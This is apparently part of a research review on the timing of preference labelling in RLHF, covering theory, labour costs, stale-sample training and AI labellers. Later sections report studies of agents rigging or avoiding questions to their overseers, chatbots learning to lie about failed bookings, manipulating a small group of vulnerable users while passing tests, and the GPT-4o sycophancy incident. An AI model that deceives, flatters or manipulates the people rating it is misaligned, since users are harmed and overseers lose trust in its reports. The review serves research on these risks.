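Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version of SE-POPO over three rounds, using Llama 3 8B and a fixed reward model to label preferences. On new prompts from the same source, it won 73.3% of comparisons, while ordinary iterative DPO won 72.4%. The gain is small, and the experiment doesn't test the predicted difference between exponential and polynomial growth.

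A second experiment tested the choice of comparison policy more directly. When one reply in each pair always came from the starting policy, iterative DPO learned to beat that policy 89% of the time, but the quality of its replies barely changed between the second and third rounds. Quality kept improving when the latest policy generated both replies. New queries therefore aren't enough to keep improving the policy if the comparisons are too easy.

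Zhan and colleagues reduce the problem in another way, by having the labeller compare single actions instead of complete runs. The exponential factor then depends on how much reward one bad action can lose, which is often far less than the total. But the labeller has to judge what the best policy would achieve after each action, which may be hard to imagine.

### Large networks and human labellers

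Most of these bounds depend on a fixed number of known features. Training a large network changes its features, so a developer can't explore every relevant direction in advance. A policy may also learn behaviour whose quality depends on something the reward model doesn't yet represent. In that case, only labels on that behaviour can help.

Fixing the features would not make the bounds practical. With 4,096 features, as in the one-pass reward models, REGIME's $\kappa^2 d^2$ is more than 400 million when the largest gap is one point, before dividing by $\varepsilon^2$. With the other settings as in the table's second row, the batch formula gives about 32,500 batches for a million comparisons. Its logarithmic growth helps less with so many features.

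The main theorems also assume that one of the reward functions or policies available to the learner matches the labeller's preferences exactly. Ackermann and colleagues showed that if none does, the best fit depends on which replies are labelled. Labels on the latest policy's replies may therefore remain useful long after the recommended number of rounds.

In the theoretical work, a round typically ends with a policy fully optimised for the labels collected so far, while PPL asks new questions after only 1,000 timesteps, when the policy may have changed very little. Anthropic's weekly retraining is closer to the theoretical setting. The theoretical results are therefore good evidence for using several well-separated rounds, but they don't show that asking thousands of times is better.

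Human labellers break other assumptions. The Bradley-Terry model gives each reply a single score, but a group of people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Wu and colleagues extend their results to preferences like these, but they still assume that the probability of each preference stays the same throughout training, whereas people can change their standards as they gain experience or get tired.

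People also make mistakes on easy comparisons. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. In the example with scores of 10 and 9, that rate would hide the rare losses to the weak reply, and telling A and B apart would take roughly 700 times as many labels as it would with no random answers. The comparison against a reply of similar quality would hardly be affected. Using replies of similar quality in the later comparisons is therefore even more important with human labellers.

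## The costs and risks of continuing to ask

Human labellers also need time to answer, and if there are many rounds, someone must be available for each one. Another risk of continuing to ask is that the policy learns from the labellers' reactions and may learn to please or mislead them.

### Labour and waiting

Contractors for Christiano and colleagues answered the average query in three to five seconds, so the experiments with people took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari game with 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage and about $25 for a day of computing. Both figures are in 2017 prices, and the labour estimate is for clips of one to two seconds, which are quick to judge.

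How long the developer waits depends on whether training pauses for the answers. Suppose an Atari run takes 24 hours of computing and needs 5,500 labels from one person, who spends four seconds on each. Pausing for every answer adds about six hours. Continuing to train avoids this delay, but the policy changes before each answer arrives. A run of 50 million timesteps advances by about 2,300 timesteps during a four-second answer and about 2 million in an hour. If the labeller goes to bed and answers eight hours later, a third of the run has passed since the clips were recorded.

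The number of rounds can matter more than the number of labels. With a budget of 10,000 labels, PPL asks for ten labels in each of 1,000 rounds. At four seconds per label, the labelling takes 11 hours. But if training also pauses for ten minutes each round to reach a labeller and return the answers, that adds 167 hours, or about a week. Ten rounds of 1,000 labels would take the same labelling time but add less than two hours of delay.

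Reading language-model replies takes longer than watching a clip. At one minute per comparison, the 200,000 labels in Asghari and colleagues' experiments would take a person about 3,300 hours. If 64 people were always ready, they could label each batch of 64 in a minute, but the 3,125 batches would still delay training by 52 hours.

### Training on slightly old samples

Asynchronous training avoids pauses by generating new behaviour while updating the policy, so the policy learns from samples that an earlier version of itself produced. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how outdated these samples can be before a language model's training suffers.

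They trained policies to summarise posts, using a frozen reward model to score the summaries and a larger gold model to measure the results. The policy generated $N$ batches of summaries, and they updated it once on each batch before it generated more. With $N = 1$, every update used summaries from the current policy. With $N = 64$, the policy generated new summaries only four times in 256 updates.

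Performance fell as $N$ grew, although $N = 1$ and $N = 2$ gave similar results. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, staleness mainly slowed progress, and policies still had about the same win rate at a given distance from the starting policy. Online DPO was the least affected by old samples and was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at $N = 64$. Larger policies were less affected by staleness, but using a larger reward model didn't reduce its effect.

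Noukhovitch and colleagues then built an asynchronous system that trained on samples one update old. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot reached the same 57.2% win rate as one trained synchronously, in 38% less time. On school maths problems, a 1-billion-parameter model got 52.6% right after 129 minutes of training, compared with 52.2% after 218 minutes for the synchronous version.

Longer lags can make training collapse. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this with automatically checkable answers as the reward. They varied $S$, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the samples, and the learning rate $\eta$, which sets the size of each update. Training stayed stable as long as $S\eta$ was below a roughly constant limit, so if the interval becomes four times as long, the updates have to be about a quarter as large.

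A lower learning rate can also hide instability. In runs that collapsed, the number of updates before the collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate, so halving the rate could double the period of apparent progress without making the run stable.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trace the instability to the weights that correct for old samples, which work like those Ackermann and colleagues gave to old labels. After a long lag, a few replies can dominate the update. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size:

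$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 99 replies have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4 instead of 100. Huang and colleagues lower the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and subtract a baseline chosen to reduce the noise in each update. With both changes, training stayed stable with samples up to 128 steps old.

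In all three studies, the samples were old but an automatic judge could score them immediately, so the results don't show how late a human label can arrive and still be useful. A late label still correctly records which of two clips the person preferred, but the policy may no longer behave like either of them, a problem Hu and colleagues found with old clips. A slow labeller is therefore less of a problem when the policy changes slowly.

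### Replacing paid labellers

A language model can provide labels at any time during training. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* introduces RL-SaLLM-F, a version of PEBBLE that uses GPT-4o-mini to label clips of a simulated robot arm. The program describes each clip as a text list of coordinates for the arm, the object and the target. It collects 2,000 labels in sessions of 20, spread over training.

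Simply replacing the simulated labeller with GPT-4o-mini failed on a button-pressing task. The language model's labels matched the true reward on only 58% of pairs, and the policy performed poorly throughout. Early clips were especially hard to compare, because an arm that drifts upwards and one that drifts backwards both miss the button, and neither is clearly the better attempt.

RL-SaLLM-F adds two remedies. It shows the language model each pair in both orders and discards the pair if the language model's choice changes, which raised accuracy on the button task to 65%. It also asks the language model to write an imagined clip that achieves the goal better than the preferred real one, and adds this comparison to the reward model's training data. With both remedies, accuracy rose to 72%. The imagined clips improved the reward model, which improved the policy and made its later attempts easier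 to tell apart.

Across eight tasks, with five runs each, RL-SaLLM-F performed about as well overall as PEBBLE with labels from the true reward, although it learned more slowly on some. On the four tasks with reported accuracy, the language model's labels matched the true reward's on 65% to 72% of pairs, and the program discarded more than a third of the pairs. Some of the mismatches may be reasonable, since the true reward always ranks one attempt higher, even when both are nearly equal failures. The larger GPT-4o was more accurate on a drawer-opening task but cost about 20 times as much for the same amount of text.

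This is good evidence that an imperfect AI labeller can sustain continuous querying, but weaker evidence about when to query. No run collected all of its labels early, and the imagined clips gave RL-SaLLM-F comparisons that PEBBLE didn't have. Guo and colleagues' experiments with smaller labellers also showed that constant availability doesn't make up for poor judgement.

Users of a deployed chatbot are another continuing source of feedback, and their ratings cost the developer nothing and cover real requests. But users usually give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single reply, so the developer doesn't get comparisons between replies. The ratings also reflect what pleased the user at that moment, which may differ from what helped.

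### A labeller the policy can influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn their goal while already pursuing it. In its main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Success earns 10 points if the goal is banking and 1 point if it is medicine, because the example assumes that reward is easier to earn in banking.

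Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother leads to 10 points, so the child asks her. The answer tells the child nothing new and only fixes the easier goal. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this riggable. A process is unriggable if the average reward function that the agent expects to learn,

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \pi]$$

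is the same whatever policy $\pi$ the agent follows. Here it depends on which parent the child asks.

The child would rig the answer by asking the mother even if asking her lost the child a point under either goal, because 9 points is more than 1. The child could have scored higher under both goals by not asking her.

An agent can also avoid a question when it expects an unwelcome answer. In a small simulated world, an agent could ask its parents which of two careers to pursue. Both parents would have said "doctor", but until it asked, the agent gave the two careers equal weight. It learned to skip the question and go straight for the money, which it valued at 4.9 points. By the parents' standard it scored −0.1, while going for the doctor's stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

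An agent can exploit even an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and also gives it the goal of making that side win. If the agent can swap the two goals before the toss, each goal still has a 50% chance, but the agent now has to make its own side lose, which is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore prefer the stronger condition that the goal depend only on facts outside the agent's control.

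One way to meet that condition is to use the answer the labeller would have given if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. Collecting every label before training does something similar, because the labeller judges only the starting policy and later policies can't affect the answers. But the labels then contain no information about behaviour that appears later. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

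Their agents plan ahead for how their actions will change the goal. The usual preference-training loop doesn't reward such planning directly, because each update maximises the current reward model's score, not the score a future reward model might give. But a policy can learn to influence its labeller without planning to. If a misleading reply happens to win a comparison, the reward model gives similar replies higher scores, and training makes them more common.

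### Learning to win users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. In each round, the users talked to the latest version of a chatbot and rated its replies, and the researchers updated the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples. They started with Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training and rarely behaved harmfully in these conversations.

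In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip but its tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it. After training, the chatbot often claimed the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In other settings, it encouraged drug use or agreed with extreme political opinions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

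The chatbot could also learn to single out the users who rewarded such behaviour. When Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users in therapy-like conversations likely to reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot recognised them from their background descriptions and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. It showed no difference from the original chatbot on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, probably because the tests didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

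Adding safety data to each round did little to reduce the harm, even when that data made up 75% of the training data, but did make the chatbot look better on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking but led it to discourage users from travelling, which was harder to detect.

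Paid labellers are harder to target individually because the policy normally has no information about who will judge a reply. Williams and colleagues note an exception when labellers chat with the model themselves, as in Anthropic's weekly rounds, because the conversation can reveal something about them.

The experiments involved no real users, and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. This design is less unrealistic given that a small minority of such users is enough to teach manipulation. But every round used new feedback, and no version was trained only on ratings of the original chatbot, so the results show that continuing feedback can teach manipulation but don't show that early feedback would have taught less.

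### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem with a deployed product. After it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, users complained that the new version flattered them. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they might have made the model flatter users more.

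According to OpenAI, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI had earlier acknowledged, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off" before the update launched, but OpenAI released it because users responded well in A/B tests, which try out a new version on a small group. After complaints, OpenAI withdrew the update and began revising how it used feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

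This case doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings, because several changes happened at once, and it covers one update instead of a measured series. But it shows that people can rate flattery highly and still object to it later. Someone may enjoy one flattering reply and become annoyed only when every reply flatters them. The test results had favoured the launch, and public complaints led to the correction.

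### Whether new labels correct flattery

Early labels can reward flattery too. Suppose labellers choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal replies 60% of the time. A reward model fitted to those labels scores the flattering reply higher by $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41 points. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by $e^{(\ln 1.5)/0.1} = 1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If 5% of replies were flattering at the start, about 75% will be flattering after training, even though labellers preferred them only mildly and no new labels favouring them were added.

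New labels help if the labellers' reaction changes. Once flattery is common, they may find it tiresome and choose the plainer reply 70% of the time. The reward model can then learn to penalise flattery, which a frozen one could not. But if they still choose the flattering reply 60% of the time, new labels will train the reward model to keep favouring flattery. Continuing to ask can correct errors in how the reward model predicts labellers' preferences, but not errors in the labellers' own judgement.

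The available evidence fits this distinction. Continued labelling has worked well when labellers can see that behaviour is bad. Ibarz and colleagues saw agents persistently exploit reward model errors only when the reward model was frozen, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a person in the loop can correct a faulty reward function as exploits appear. But when users enjoy the bad behaviour or can't detect it, the simulated conversations and the GPT-4o update suggest that new feedback can reinforce it.

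No experiment here compares early and continuing labels from the same easily misled labeller, so it's unclear which effect is larger for flattery. The booking task would be a good test. Users rating the original chatbot would see few lies to reward, which favours early collection. But their ratings would also reflect irritation at error messages, and a policy trained to avoid that irritation might still start lying. A labeller who could see that the booking had failed could mark the lie down under either schedule, so giving labellers better information may matter more than when they are asked.

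### Changes in labellers' standards

Labellers' standards can also change without any influence from the policy. People get tired, get better at spotting mistakes or leave the project, and a longer labelling period gives these changes more time to build up. There is little evidence on how much they matter. On most Atari games, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels worked about as well as simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. They suggested mistakes, disagreement between contractors and uneven working rates as possible reasons, but did not measure whether individual contractors' answers changed over time. Bai and colleagues suspected that their crowdworkers improved over time.

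If labellers become stricter about everything, their comparisons usually stay the same because both replies in a pair look worse, but their ratings of individual replies fall. If users approve of 60% of a chatbot's replies in January but only 40% of equally good ones in June, a model trained on all the ratings may score the January replies higher.

A change in what labellers value affects comparisons as well. Suppose they choose the longer reply 70% of the time in the first 5,000 labels and 40% of the time in the next 5,000. A reward model trained on all 10,000 with equal weight will predict 55%, so it will still favour longer replies after the labellers have come to prefer shorter ones. Training only on recent labels adapts faster, but it is a mistake if the labellers' choices changed because they were tired.

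A developer can detect such changes by mixing old pairs into new rounds. If labellers repeat their earlier choice 80% of the time after a day but only 70% of the time after three months, with 200 repeated pairs in each test, the difference is a little over two standard errors. AI labellers are easier to keep constant because the developer can keep using one version of the model, as RL-SaLLM-F did with GPT-4o-mini. This also preserves any biases in that version.

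A developer who shows labellers the same pairs again can find out whether their standards have changed, but not why. After months of reading a policy's confident answers, labellers may prefer confidence because they have learned that those answers are usually right, or because they are used to the style. To distinguish these causes, the developer could show the same pairs to new labellers who have never read the policy's output, and give both groups the correct answers to check against. If only the experienced labellers choose confident answers that are wrong, the policy has probably influenced their judgement.
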